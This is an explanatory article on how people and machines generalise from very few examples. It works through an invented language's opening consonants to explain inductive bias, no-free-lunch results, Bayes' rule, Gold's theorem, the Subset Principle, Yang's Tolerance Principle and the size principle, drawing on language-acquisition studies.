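# How People and Machines Generalise from Very Small Sets of Examples

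## What it means to generalise from a few examples

To generalise is to apply what has been learned from some cases to new ones. A child who has heard people call three animals "dog" tries the word on a fourth, and a spam filter sorts this month's mail using what it learned from last month's. David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that past cases never logically settle the next one, and philosophers have argued about it since. Linguists, psychologists and computer scientists mostly take it as given that people and machines generalise anyway, often quite well, and ask how they do it. Small sets of examples are useful for studying this question because a handful of examples fits an enormous number of rules, so much of what a learner concludes from them has to come from the learner.

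The first few words of an invented language are *belu*, *dano*, *bina* and *doru*. Each begins with [b] or [d] (the square brackets mark sounds, not letters). The language may allow words to begin only with these two sounds, with any voiced consonant, or with any sound at all. Speakers make voiced consonants with the vocal folds vibrating, and can feel the buzz with a hand on the throat during a long [z] but not a long [s].

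A phonotactic pattern is a regularity in where sounds may occur. To make "anything" countable, we can limit this language's opening sounds to the twelve consonants that Linzen and Gallagher used in *Rapid generalization in phonotactic learning* (2017). Six are voiced, [b d g v z ð], and six are their voiceless partners, [p t k f s θ]. The sound [ð] begins *this*, and [θ] begins *thin*. The set leaves out other voiced consonants found in English, such as [l] and [w]. The first rule then permits two opening sounds, the second six and the third twelve.

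All four words fit all three rules, and so would a fifth word in [b]. A learner who settles on one rule, or leans towards one, has an inductive bias, which is something that makes a learner prefer one hypothesis (a candidate rule or category) to another when the examples fit both. Griffiths, in *Bayesian models as tools for exploring inductive biases*, applies the term to both people and machines, and it does not imply prejudice or error. The bias might be inborn, acquired by learning English, or a side effect of how someone built the machine.

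The three rules also nest. The voiced rule permits every word that the [b]-or-[d] rule permits, and "anything" permits all of those and more. One hypothesis is broader than another, and the other narrower, when it covers everything the other covers and more. Many pairs of hypotheses have no such order. "Opens with a stop" (a consonant that briefly blocks the breath completely, here [b d g p t k]) also fits the four words, but it is neither broader nor narrower than the voiced rule. *A tutorial introduction to Bayesian models of cognitive development* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2011) describes the same structure in word meanings. Labradors nest inside dogs and dogs inside animals, but "pets" cuts across these categories, since many Labradors are pets and some are not.

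Because the rules are nested, a learner who gets only positive evidence (examples of what the language allows but not of what it forbids) can discover that a rule is too narrow but not that it is too broad. The word *gamu* would refute the narrowest rule, and *kamu* would refute the voiced one. No word could refute "anything", because that rule allows every word in the narrower languages.

### Why a learner cannot do without a bias

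The computer scientist Tom Mitchell argued in 1980, in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations*, that a learner with no bias cannot go beyond its data. The [b]-and-[d] language is small enough to check this by counting. An unbiased learner admits every possible rule about opening sounds and favours none of them. Each rule is a list of permitted consonants, so twelve consonants make 2¹² = 4,096 possible lists. Hearing [b] and [d] rules out every list that lacks either one, which leaves 1,024. Of these, 512 permit [g] and 512 forbid it. The split for [p] is the same, so the learner has no more reason to expect *gamu* than *pamu*. More words do not help. A learner who has heard five of the six voiced consonants still has 128 lists left, and 64 of them permit the sixth.

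*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) proves the general version. Suppose a rule gives one of *k* answers to each of *n* questions, and the learner has seen the answers to *m* of them. Then *k*ⁿ⁻ᵐ rules still fit those answers, and for any remaining question, equal numbers of these rules give each of the *k* possible answers.

In one worked example, a rule takes whole numbers from 0 to 18 to whole numbers in the same range, and it takes 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11. Asked where it takes 0, most people will want to answer 0, which fits the straight line *x*. But the rule *x* + (*x* − 4)(*x* − 8)(*x* − 11), with arithmetic that wraps round at 19, also fits all three observations, and it gives 9. Counting the alternatives does not show that the second rule is more contrived. The first is one of 361 straight lines and the second is one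 of 130,321 cubics and simpler curves, but the second also belongs to a family of 361, the cubics that share its two leading terms. A reader who thinks that family looks rigged, but the straight lines do not, is relying on a preference they already had.

Results of this kind are called no-free-lunch theorems, and Wolpert and Schaffer published the best-known ones in the 1990s. They show that no learning procedure beats any other on cases it has not seen, when performance is averaged over all possible worlds with equal weight. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, give the example of someone who guesses each morning, for three days, whether the oatmeal will be tasty. There are eight possible histories and 128 possible guessing strategies. Each strategy is right on all three mornings in one history, on two mornings in three histories, on one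 morning in three histories, and on none in one history. Averaged over the eight histories, expecting tomorrow to resemble today therefore does no better than expecting the opposite.

This result shows less than it may seem to, because it gives every history equal weight. That amounts to assuming a world where the past carries no information about the future. Unsurprisingly, all learners do equally well in such a world, but Sterkenburg and Grünwald find no good argument for supposing that ours is one. They accept a weaker result, that any procedure that works from data alone will do badly in some situation where another procedure does well. A bias is therefore unavoidable, but some biases may suit the actual world better than others. Wolpert's later paper, *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), similarly gives a formula in which a learner's performance depends on how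 well its biases match the problems it meets.

Real-world learning problems are far from random. In *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity, and the Role of Inductive Biases*, Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) used trained neural networks to compress the labels in various tabular and image datasets. For most datasets, the compressed labels were well below the length that random labels would need. They argue that real datasets share enough structure for a single learner that favours simple regularities to do well on a great many of them.

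A learner that just prefers the simplest rule does not escape the problem, because that preference is itself a bias. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, argue that favouring individual rules for their simplicity is a substantive assumption about the world, and that calling it "simplicity" tends to obscure this. Simplicity also depends on the vocabulary at hand. A learner who represents voicing can describe a set of six consonants as "voiced", while one who does not has to list them. Past experience can reshape a bias but cannot supply the first one. Ebtekar and colleagues treat a series of learning problems as one large problem, to which the same count applies. Without some initial bias, the problems already solved carry no information about the next.

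### Prior, likelihood and Bayes' rule

A bias can take the form of a restriction, where some hypotheses never enter the running at all, or of a preference among the ones that do. Bayes' rule is the standard way of putting numbers on both. It needs two quantities for each hypothesis. The prior is how strongly the learner believes the hypothesis before seeing the data (zero, for a hypothesis the learner cannot entertain). The likelihood is how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. Multiply the two, then divide by the sum of these products over all the hypotheses so that the results add up to one:

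P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) ÷ Σ P(d | h′) × P(h′)

The result, P(h | d), is the posterior, the learner's belief in hypothesis *h* after seeing data *d*.

Perfors and colleagues work through a case in which a friend is coughing and the only possible causes are a cold, heartburn and lung cancer. They set the priors at 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the chance of a cough under each at 0.8, 0.1 and 0.9. Multiplying each prior by the matching chance of a cough gives 0.40, 0.04 and 0.09, which sum to 0.53, so the probability of a cold is 0.40 ÷ 0.53, or about 75%. Cancer explains the cough slightly better than a cold does, but it is less probable overall because its prior is much lower.

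A learner of the invented words might give the [b]-or-[d] rule a prior of 0.2, the voiced rule 0.5 and "anything" 0.3, and ask only whether each rule permits the words so far. All three do, so each has a likelihood of 1 and the posteriors equal the priors. The learner's confidence that a word may open with [g] is the total belief in the rules that permit it, 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. For [p] it is 0.3. A second learner, with priors of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, hears the same four words and has a confidence of 0.3 for [g] and 0.1 for [p]. The two disagree only because their priors differ. If both then hear *kamu*, the likelihood of the first two rules drops to zero and the learners agree completely.

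(Likelihoods need not be all-or-nothing. If the learner takes the words to be random draws from the language, each new word in [b] or [d] counts in favour of the narrower rules, an effect known as the size principle.)

Griffiths gives a more general reason why bias matters most when there are few examples. He generated ten noisy points from a quadratic curve and fitted a straight line, a quadratic and an eighth-degree polynomial to them, then did the same for a hundred fresh samples. The straight lines missed the true curve in much the same way every time. The eighth-degree curves came close to it on average but varied wildly between samples because they also fitted the noise. The quadratics did best because the true curve was a quadratic. With a hundred points per sample instead of ten, the extra freedom of the eighth-degree curves did little harm. A learner can therefore be flexible when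 it has plenty of data, but with only ten points it needs a bias that happens to suit the problem.

### How experimenters measure breadth

Experimenters can't observe a participant's prior directly, so they infer it from what the participant accepts. In Linzen and Gallagher's first experiment, for example, participants heard invented words that began with five of the six voiced consonants, or with five of the six voiceless ones. The experimenters held back the sixth. Participants then heard new words and answered yes or no when asked whether each could belong to the language.

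There were three kinds of test word. Suppose the training words were *ganu*, *belu*, *vimu*, *zela* and *ðano*, so that [d] is the missing voiced consonant. The test word *zini* is attested, meaning that the word is new but its first sound occurred in training. *Dimu* is conforming, because its first sound is new but fits the pattern. *Talu* is nonconforming, because [t] is voiceless and breaks the pattern. (Attested words here also fit the pattern, but "conforming" by itself usually means the unattested kind.) If people accept *dimu* more readily than *talu*, they have generalised beyond the sounds they heard. If they accept *zini* more readily than *dimu*, they have also learned something about the particular sounds. An experimenter who counted both *zini* and *dimu* simply as "correct" could not distinguish these two kinds of learning.

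Linzen and Gallagher gave separate groups one, two, four or eight sets of five words, so participants heard between five and forty words. Comparing the groups shows how generalisation changes with exposure. They also varied which consonant was missing from participant to participant, so that a peculiarity of [d] would not be mistaken for a general effect.

In a second language, half of the training words repeated a consonant, as *pipa* does, and people had to judge new words with repetitions, such as *keku*. People might have preferred words that fit the pattern even before the experiment, so Linzen and Gallagher trained another group on eight words with no repetitions and gave them the same unattested test words. If that group had also favoured repetition, the preference could not have been attributed to the training.

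The method is poor at showing how far people generalise. Even after eight sets, people in the first experiment said yes to nonconforming words about 60% of the time. Those words still had two syllables, stress on the first and an opening consonant, just like the training words, and Linzen and Gallagher suspect that people would have accepted something like *ulpiuzi* less often. A gap between conforming and nonconforming words shows that people generalise less to nonconforming words, not that they don't generalise to them at all.

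### Three claims about breadth

"Learners start broad and then narrow down" sounds like one claim and contains at least three. The first is that early generalisation is broad: after very few examples, people accept conforming words about as readily as attested ones, and both more readily than nonconforming ones. The second is that the preference for attested items grows with exposure. The third is that acceptance of unattested items shrinks. These invented acceptance rates show how the last two can come apart:

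| | Attested | Conforming | Nonconforming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both learners, after 5 words | 70% | 70% | 50% |
| Learner A, after 40 words | 90% | 70% | 50% |
| Learner B, after 40 words | 70% | 55% | 50% |

Both learners start broad and end up preferring attested words, but only learner B has narrowed its generalisation. Learner A has become surer of the familiar sounds and is exactly as willing as before to accept a new voiced sound. Reporting only the gap between attested and conforming words would make the two learners look alike.

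The claims also need different evidence. To support early breadth, researchers must show that two acceptance rates are roughly equal. Failing to find a difference is weak support, since a small or noisy experiment can miss real differences. Linzen and Gallagher therefore calculated a Bayes factor, which compares how well "no difference" and "some difference" account for the answers. To show a growing preference, researchers must measure the gap between the rates at several amounts of exposure. To show shrinking acceptance, they must track the rate for conforming words on its own over time. This last claim bears on indirect negative evidence, which concerns whether a learner who keeps hearing [b] and [d] but never [g] comes to treat the absence of [g] as a reason to reject it. Linzen and Gallagher's participants looked more like learner A.

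## The view that learners start narrow and widen

Positive evidence can correct a rule that is too narrow but not one that is too broad. Linguists call the danger of guessing too broadly the subset problem, because the true language is then a subset of the one the learner has adopted.

The same problem arises in grammar. *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science* (Johnson, 2004) describes a child who is learning English but also allows sentences with the verb first, such as *Kicked Mary the boy*. Everything adults say fits this larger language, and adults seldom tell children what English forbids. Hardly anyone, for instance, has told a child that *mpepm* could not be an English word, an example from Linzen and Gallagher. Yet children end up speaking ordinary English. They may make the mistake and have some way to correct it. On the narrow-first view, they mostly avoid it by starting with a narrow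 guess and widening it only when an example requires it.

### Gold's theorem

The best-known mathematical result about learning from positive evidence comes from E. Mark Gold's 1967 paper *Language Identification in the Limit*. It depends heavily on its definitions, which Johnson sets out:

- A language is any set of sentences, and the target comes from some fixed class of languages.
- The learner hears an endless sequence of sentences from the target. Every sentence of the language turns up at least once, in any order and with any number of repeats, and nothing from outside the language turns up.
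- A learner is any function that takes the sentences heard so far and returns a guess.
- The learner succeeds if, after some finite time, its guess is exactly right and never changes again. To learn a language it must succeed on every possible sequence, and to learn a class it must learn every language in it.

The theorem says that no learner can learn a class that contains an endless chain of languages, each inside the next, plus one more language that pools all their sentences. (Gold's own version concerns any class with all the finite languages and at least one infinite one.)

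Languages built from a single syllable are enough to show why. The first language in the chain has only the word *ba*, the second has *ba* and *baba*, the third adds *bababa*, and so on. The pooled language allows *ba* any number of times. A hostile teacher could repeat *ba* until the learner guesses the first language, then mix in *baba* until the learner guesses the second, and so on up the chain. If the learner follows every step, it never settles on a guess, and the teacher has in effect been reciting the pooled language, which the learner therefore fails to learn. If the learner stops following, because it has jumped ahead to the pooled language or stuck at an earlier one, the teacher stays with the current language for ever, and the learner never learns it.

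A cautious learner, one that always guesses the smallest language consistent with its data, will learn every language in the chain but never settle on the language that combines them all. Labelling strings as inside or outside the language removes this difficulty, which is why many people took the theorem to show that children need either correction or a lot of inborn grammar.

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out which classes of languages Gold's theorem does not apply to. Each language in the class must have a finite set of sentences that no smaller language in the class also contains. Once a learner has heard those sentences, it can guess that language without risk of overshooting. The pooled *ba* language has no such set, because any finite collection of its words also fits a smaller language in the class. The 4,096 possible lists of opening consonants each have such a set, consisting of one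 word for each permitted sound, so Gold's theorem does not apply to the invented language.

Johnson thinks we can learn little about children from the theorem either. It covers learners with every sort of bias or memory limit, including one that gives up a broad guess after 1,000 sentences without the cases it expected. But a child hears ordinary speech instead of sentences chosen by a hostile teacher, needs only to come close to the adults' language, and has to finish in a few years, or 4,280,000 sentences by one estimate Johnson cites. If Gold's set-up had any fixed deadline, almost nothing would be learnable, because the teacher could spend the whole time on sentences that two languages share. Johnson compares the theorem to Gödel's proof that no accurate calculator can compute every truth of arithmetic, a limit that doesn't affect the ordinary use of calculators.

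### The Subset Principle

The subset problem needs only two nested languages, so it doesn't depend on Gold's theorem, which uses an endless chain of them. The linguist François Dell proposed a remedy in 1981. When one of two competing grammars generates a proper subset of the other's language, the child should, in the words Linzen and Gallagher quote, "select the less inclusive one". Robert Berwick took up the idea in 1985, and it became known as the Subset Principle. A learner who follows it can still be wrong, but only in ways that some later example will correct.

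Taken literally, the principle can rule out generalisation altogether. If all 4,096 lists are available, the smallest list that fits [b] and [d] contains only those two sounds. A learner who follows the principle always ends up with the right list, but only by memorising each sound. A cautious learner can generalise only if the theorist leaves some sets out of its hypotheses. Linguists usually do this with features such as voicing, so that the learner can represent "voiced consonants" but not "[b], [z] and [k]".

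The principle also does not determine how to choose between rules that overlap without nesting, such as "opens with a voiced consonant" and "opens with a stop". A working model of a cautious learner therefore needs a definite set of features and a procedure for choosing among them.

### The minimal generalisation learner

*Modeling English Past Tense Intuitions with Minimal Generalization* (Albright and Hayes, 2002) describes a program that takes in pairs of present and past forms and works upwards from individual words to more general rules.

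The program first turns each pair into a rule for that word alone, such as "add [t] after *miss*" or "add [t] after *press*". Then it compares rules that make the same change. Working backward from the ending, it keeps the sounds the two words share. At the first place where they differ, it keeps only the features the two sounds have in common, and it lets anything stand before that. *Miss* and *press* share a final [s] and have similar vowels, so they yield "add [t] after an [s] that follows a vowel of this kind". *Hug* and *rub* end in [g] and [b]. In the feature system Albright and Hayes use, the smallest class containing both is the voiced stops [b d g], so the program adds [d] after any voiced stop, including one that didn't end any verb in its examples.

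The program repeats these comparisons as words come in, and it keeps the narrow rules alongside the broader ones. To score a rule, it divides the number of verbs the rule gets right by the number the rule could apply to. Because 5 out of 5 is weaker evidence than 990 out of 1,000, the program adds 0.5 to the first number and 1 to the second before dividing, which gives 0.92 and 0.99. It then subtracts a margin that shrinks as the number of verbs grows. When several rules could make the same change to a new verb, the program uses the one with the highest score. *Inductive Learning with Minimal Generalization*, a class handout from the UCLA linguistics department, adds the conjecture that children begin by memorising pairs of present and past forms, then build a grammar from them.

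The same method works on opening sounds. After *belu*, the learner has nothing to compare the word with. The smallest class that contains [b] is [b] itself, so the learner accepts only new words that start with [b], and hearing more of them doesn't change the rule. The next word is *dano*. [b] and [d] are both voiced and both stops, but speakers make them at different places in the mouth. The learner keeps the two shared features and drops the third, which leaves [b d g]. It will now accept *gamu* but not *vimu* or *pamu*. This rule is narrower than either "voiced" or "stop" alone, so the learner doesn't have to choose between them. A word in [v] would leave only voicing in common and widen the rule to the six voiced consonants, and a word in [k] after that would widen it to all twelve consonants.

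Experimenters have since used invented languages to test two predictions that follow from this procedure. The first is that a learner should not generalise at all from a single sound. The second is that a learner that has accepted [g] should go on accepting it, however long [g] fails to appear, because the procedure does not treat its absence as evidence. Models that do use absences, as indirect negative evidence, address the subset problem differently.

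Albright and Hayes found that strict minimal generalisation was too cautious for English. In the past tense, regular verbs like *hug* add [d] and regular verbs like *miss* add [t], depending on whether the verb's last sound is voiced. A strictly minimal learner never tries [d] after *miss*, so it never learns that [d] and [t] are two forms of one regular ending. They had to let the program try each ending wherever it had already found the other.

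The evidence for the resulting model comes from people's judgements of made-up verbs. Albright and Hayes (2003), in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses*, found that ratings of an invented past tense depended on the sound of the verb, even when the past tense was regular. A single "add *-ed*" rule can't explain this, but a collection of narrow and broad rules with different scores can. A rival model that relied only on similarity to known verbs did badly, partly because one similar verb could lead it to give an odd past tense a high score. These results support the idea that speakers retain narrow rules, but they don't show that the narrow rules came first, because the people tested already knew English.

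### Do children begin with particular verbs?

The psychologist Michael Tomasello has argued that a child's first grammar consists of separate patterns for separate words. On his account, a two-year-old knows how to use *give* and how to use *want*, but has no general notion of a verb with a subject and an object. In *The Price of Linguistic Productivity*, Yang (2016) quotes Tomasello as saying that children "sometimes have a set expression readily available" and simply retrieve it. General grammar comes later, he argues, as the child notices what the separate patterns have in common.

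Part of the evidence for this view comes from recordings of children's speech. *A Formalist Perspective on Language Acquisition* (Yang, 2018) lists the studies that the view's supporters cite most. Tomasello (1992) reported that most early verbs occurred in only one or very few kinds of sentence. Pizzuto and Caselli (1994) found that Italian children used almost half of their verbs in just one of the six person and number forms, and only 13% in four or more. Pine and Lieven (1997) found that only 20–40% of the nouns that children used with *a* or *the* occurred with both.

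Children may use a verb in ways that recordings happen to miss, so Tomasello and others also taught children invented verbs, which let the experimenter control every use of the verb the child heard. In a 1998 study, Tomasello and Patricia Brooks taught two-year-olds a verb in sentences like *The sock is tamming*. They then showed the children a dog making something else tam and asked what the dog was doing. Few children said anything like *He's tamming the car*, though they used familiar verbs in such sentences.

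Yang's main objection to the evidence from recordings is that nobody had worked out what the recordings would look like if children did have general rules. For example, *give me* seems to be a fixed phrase, but it occurs about as often as one would expect if children were combining *give* freely with whichever pronoun they needed. In the transcripts of three well-studied American children, Adam, Eve and Sarah, *give me* occurs 95 times, *give him* 15 times and *give her* 12 times. *Me* therefore accounts for 78% of these combinations, close to its 77% share of all the uses of *me*, *him* and *her* in the same transcripts.

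The figures for *a* and *the* have a similar explanation. A noun that a child says only once can't occur with both words, and a noun that a child says twice will occur with both only half the time, even if the two words are equally likely. Most nouns in any recording are rare because of Zipf's law, which says that the second most common word occurs about half as often as the most common one, the third about a third as often, and so on. Yang used the law to calculate how much overlap free combination would produce. The calculation predicted that 33.7% of Adam's nouns would occur with both words, and 32.3% did. For Naomi, another child, the predicted figure was 21.8% and the actual figure was 19.8%. In a large collection of printed adult English, the actual figure was 25.2%, lower than Adam's. The method can also detect a lack of general rules. The signs of Nim Chimpsky, a chimpanzee whose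 trainers taught him sign language, fell far below the expected diversity.

Caroline Rowland countered with a 2013 study by Pine and colleagues, in which children showed less overlap than adults in some matched samples. Yang replies that the method underrates people who talk less, and that it would rate one adult in a well-known set of recordings as less capable than another simply for talking less.

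The evidence from invented verbs is harder to dismiss, but it is mixed. Yang cites experiments in which three-year-olds who learned an invented verb of giving used it productively in the constructions English has for such verbs. These children were older than the ones who heard *tamming*, and the construction was different, so both results may well be right. Also, a two-year-old who avoids a new sentence may know the general pattern but lack the confidence to use it with a verb they have just learned.

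Yang himself accepts that some rules start out tied to particular words. Adam's recordings begin at two years and three months, and for the first eight months, whenever he marked the past tense of an irregular verb, he did so correctly. Then, at two years and eleven months, he said *What dat feeled like*. He can't have copied *feeled* from an adult, so by then he must have had a general rule. A narrow-first theory predicts the pattern of those first eight months. But Adam combined *a* and *the* freely with nouns from the start of his recordings, so a theory also has to explain why some rules become general so much sooner than others.

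### The Tolerance Principle

Yang's explanation is a threshold. According to his Tolerance Principle, a rule that could apply to *N* words in a child's vocabulary becomes general only if the number of exceptions, *e*, is small enough:

e ≤ N ÷ ln N

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If there are more exceptions than this, the child memorises the words that follow the rule and doesn't extend it to others.

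Yang's *A User's Guide to the Tolerance Principle* derives the threshold from the time it takes to find a word's form. He imagines a speaker going down a list of words in order of frequency, one step per word. Without a rule, the list contains all *N* words. A rule shortens the list to the exceptions, but the speaker has to pass every one of them before applying the rule to a regular word. If frequencies follow Zipf's law, a list of 100 words takes 19.3 steps on average. A rule with 10 exceptions lowers the average to 9.3, so it is worth having, but one with 30 exceptions raises it to 23.3. The break-even point is in the low twenties of exceptions, and *N* ÷ ln *N* is a convenient approximation.

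| Words (N) | ln N | Exceptions allowed (N ÷ ln N) | As a share of N |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.30 | 4.3 | 43% |
| 100 | 4.61 | 21.7 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 144.8 | 14% |

A rule over 10 words can have up to 4 exceptions and a rule over 100 words up to 21, rounding down to whole numbers. The proportion of exceptions allowed is higher in a small vocabulary, which should make rules easier to learn for a child who knows few words.

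That advantage doesn't help with the English past tense, because so many of the most common verbs are irregular. Of the 200 verbs that occur most often in the past tense in speech to children, 76 are irregular, about twice the limit of 37. A fuller list of 1,022 verbs has only 127 irregulars, which is below its limit of 147. A child should therefore memorise past tenses for a while and then acquire the rule quite suddenly, much as Adam did. Adam's numbers don't fit exactly, though. By the time he said *feeled*, he had used 300 verbs, 57 of them irregular, and the limit for 300 is 52. Yang suggests that the recordings missed some of his regular verbs, which tend to be rarer.

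Under the principle, learners can also start broad and narrow later. A rule can have few enough exceptions to be accepted in a small vocabulary but too many in a larger one. Yang counts verbs of giving and telling that allow sentences like *I gave her a book*. Of the 40 most common, 10 don't allow it, which is within the limit of 10.8 exceptions. Of the 50 most common, 16 don't, which exceeds the limit of 12.8. On this account, children should first overgeneralise, making errors such as *I said her no*, and later stop doing so.

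### Testing the threshold

Schuler, Yang and Newport tested the threshold in *Testing the Tolerance Principle* (2016), using an invented language of nine nouns, for which the limit is 4.1 exceptions. Fifteen children aged five to eight and twenty adults heard 72 sentences about pictures of objects. In one version, five nouns formed their plural with *ka* and the other four each had a different marker. In the other, three nouns took *ka* and six were exceptions. The participants then saw new objects, heard their singular names, and had to produce the plurals.

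Children who had learned the version with four exceptions used *ka* on 91.7% of the new plurals, and six out of seven used it every time. Children who had learned the version with six exceptions used it on 16.9%, and only one in eight used it every time. The regular nouns were the most frequent, so even in the second version *ka* marked 58.3% of the plural sentences the children heard. They seem to have counted how many different nouns took *ka*, not how often they heard it. Adults used *ka* at rates close to those they had heard, 65.0% after hearing it 75% of the time and 51.7% after hearing it 58.3% of the time. The difference between the two adult rates was not statistically significant.

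The contrast among the children is striking for such a small group, but the rule "generalise if most of the words agree" predicts it too, since five nouns out of nine is a majority and three is not. An experiment by Emond and Shi, which Yang describes, comes closer to separating this rule from Yang's formula. They gave 16 items to 14-month-olds, and the formula's limit for 16 items is 5.8 exceptions. The infants generalised a word-order pattern when 11 items followed it and 5 did not, but failed to generalise when the split was 10 to 6, even though 10 is also a majority.

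Critics have focused on the derivation. Kapatsinski doubts that a brain which does many things at once searches word by word, as do Wittenberg and Jackendoff. Yang replies that parallel hardware can produce serial behaviour. He adds that, in data on almost 40,000 words, frequency rank is better than raw frequency at predicting how fast people recognise a word.

Yang's own admissions are more damaging. The logarithm approximates a sum, and does so well only when *N* is large. With the exact sum, the limit for nine nouns drops from 4 to 3, and the principle predicts that the children should not have generalised. (Comparing the two search times directly still narrowly favours the rule with four exceptions, at 3.08 steps against 3.18.) The actual word frequencies pose a worse problem. The five regular nouns were the most common, but a learner using the rule would have to check four rare exceptions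 before reaching them. With exact Zipfian frequencies that takes about 3.7 steps on average, so memorising all nine nouns would have been quicker. Emond and Shi's items were all equally frequent, which violates the assumption of Zipfian frequencies. Yang calls the principle's success puzzling and says nobody knows how the brain might implement it. The experiments therefore support a threshold of roughly this size much better than they support the explanation for it.

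Applying the formula also takes judgement about which words to count. Adele Goldberg objected that children know a great many nouns but hear few of them with *pre-*, so under the formula they could never learn the prefix. Yang answered that a noun a child knows doesn't count towards every construction it might appear in. Hans-Olav Enger argued in 2022 that the number of words following a pattern isn't enough to determine whether the pattern is productive. Yang (2023) replied that he had never said it was, since frequency always interacts with the rest of the grammar.

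German plurals show how much the choice matters. Among 458 common nouns, the most widespread of the five endings covers only 172, so no ending is close to the threshold. Yang gets several productive rules by dividing the nouns by gender and the sound of the last syllable, then applying the formula to each group. An analyst free to divide the words in any way could get almost any rule past the threshold, so Yang requires independent evidence that children know the categories early enough to use them. There is some evidence for gender, as children in one study marked German gender correctly about 80% of the time before they were three.

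## The view that learners start broad because simple hypotheses win on little data

The minimal generalisation learner never has to abandon a rule for being too broad, because it widens its rules only when a new word requires it. A learner could instead start with a broad rule and narrow it, but it would then need evidence against a rule that fits every example it has heard. That evidence can only come from noticing that it hasn't heard some of the words the rule predicts.

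If the invented language let words begin with any voiced consonant, words beginning with [g], [v], [z] and [ð] should turn up before long, but *belu*, *dano*, *bina* and *doru* all begin with [b] or [d]. That might be a coincidence in four words, but it would be hard to explain in forty. This kind of absence is indirect negative evidence. C. L. Baker pointed out in 1979 that a child never hears most of the correct sentences of a language, so the absence of any one sentence shows very little. Absence matters only when a rule gives the learner good reason to expect the missing cases, and the strength of that reason can be calculated using probability theory.

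### The argument in probabilities and in bits

Suppose that speakers draw words at random from those the language allows, and that every permitted opening sound is equally common. If the language allows only [b] and [d], a word has a 1/2 chance of beginning with [b]. If it allows all six voiced consonants, the chance is 1/6. Every word in [b] or [d] is therefore three times as probable under the narrow rule as under the broad one, and a series of *n* such words is 3ⁿ times as probable. This is the size principle: when examples are random draws from a category, each one favours the smaller categories that contain it. (Psychologists have used the same principle to predict people's guesses in a game where they see a few numbers and decide which others belong with them.)

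Suppose the learner considers only these two rules and initially thinks the broad one is 20 times as probable as the narrow one. By Bayes' rule, the odds of the narrow rule against the broad one are 3ⁿ to 20 after *n* words. They are 9 to 20 after two words and 27 to 20 after three, so the narrow rule becomes the more probable one at the third word.

The same calculation can be done in bits. A bit is the answer to one yes-or-no question, and the shortest code for an event of probability *p* uses log₂(1/*p*) bits, so more common events get shorter codes. The description length of a hypothesis is the number of bits needed to state it plus the number needed to state the data using it. An opening sound takes log₂ 2 = 1 bit under the narrow rule and log₂ 6 = 2.6 bits under the broad rule. The rest of the word takes the same number of bits under both. The narrow rule's prior is 20 times smaller,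 so the rule itself takes log₂ 20 = 4.3 more bits to state. It uses 1.6 fewer bits for each word, which adds up to 3.2 bits after two words and 4.8 after three, so its description length becomes the shorter of the two at the third word.

| Words heard | Odds, narrow to broad | Confidence that [g] is allowed | Bits, broad rule | Bits, narrow rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 20 | 95% | 0.0 | 4.3 |
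| 1 | 3 to 20 | 87% | 2.6 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 9 to 20 | 69% | 5.2 | 6.3 |
| 3 | 27 to 20 | 43% | 7.8 | 7.3 |
| 4 | 81 to 20 | 20% | 10.3 | 8.3 |
| 5 | 243 to 20 | 8% | 12.9 | 9.3 |

The bit counts leave out the bits needed to state the broad rule, since only the difference between the totals matters. The two methods agree because logarithms turn Bayes' product of prior and likelihood into a sum, so the hypothesis with the shortest total description is also the most probable. A learner that always adopts the single best rule switches abruptly at the third word, while one that weighs both rules by their probability gradually loses confidence in [g].

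The learner described earlier, with priors of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 for the three rules, remained 80% confident in [g] because it checked only whether each rule permitted the four words. If it had treated the same words as random draws, its confidence would have dropped to 3%.

*The learnability of abstract syntactic principles* (Perfors, Tenenbaum and Regier, 2010) describes the result as a probabilistic version of the Subset Principle. The likelihood gains weight with every example while the prior stays fixed, so with enough data the learner settles on the narrowest rule that fits, as a cautious learner would. With only a few examples, the prior can still lead the learner to a broader rule.

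### Where the preference for broad rules comes from

Odds of 20 to 1 make the arithmetic easy, but counting the possible rules gives a similar figure. Twelve consonants form 66 different pairs, while a single feature picks out only four classes: the voiced consonants, the voiceless ones, the stops, and the fricatives (sounds such as [s] and [v], made by forcing air through a narrow gap). Suppose the learner gives the 66 pairs the same total prior as the four classes. Each class then has 16.5 times the prior of each pair, and the [b]-or-[d] rule again overtakes the voiced rule at the third word. The narrow rule has a lower prior because it is one of many equally narrow rules, and singling it out takes more information.

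Perfors and colleagues build the same idea into their priors for grammars. They treat a grammar as the result of a series of choices, and its prior falls as the number of choices and the number of options for each choice increase. *Language Learning From Positive Evidence, Reconsidered* (Hsu, Chater and Vitányi, 2013) gives the most general version, in which monkeys type computer programs at random. Each additional bit in a program halves the chance that a monkey will type it, so short programs are far more probable than long ones.

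All these priors favour simple rules, but simple rules are not always broad. "Opens with [b]" is as narrow as a rule can be, yet it is simple, being one of only twelve rules of its kind. If those twelve share the same total prior as the four classes, the voiced rule has only three times the prior of "opens with [b]". A word in [b] is six times as probable under the narrower rule, so that rule becomes the more probable of the two after a single example. On this view, learners generalise broadly when their examples are too varied to fit a simple narrow rule. Adults seem to learn patterns over whole classes of sounds before patterns about particular sounds, and Linzen and O'Donnell (2015) set out to model this ordering in *A model of rapid phonotactic generalization*.

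### The assumption of random draws

The size principle holds only if the examples are random draws from the category. Suppose a learner instead makes up words and asks a native speaker whether each one is allowed. The speaker would say yes to *belu* under either rule, so the answer doesn't favour the narrow one, and neither would a thousand more like it. People seem to notice the difference to some extent. Fernbach (2006), in *Sampling Assumptions and the Size Principle in Property Induction*, found that they followed the principle more often, though not consistently, when he made random sampling explicit.

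The hostile teacher in Gold's theorem also violates the assumption, by choosing sentences to mislead the learner. If sentences instead appear with the frequencies that the grammar gives them, the theorem no longer applies. Feldman, Gips, Horning and Reder proved in 1969 that a learner who sees such sentences becomes increasingly likely to identify the right grammar, although it can never be certain that it has.

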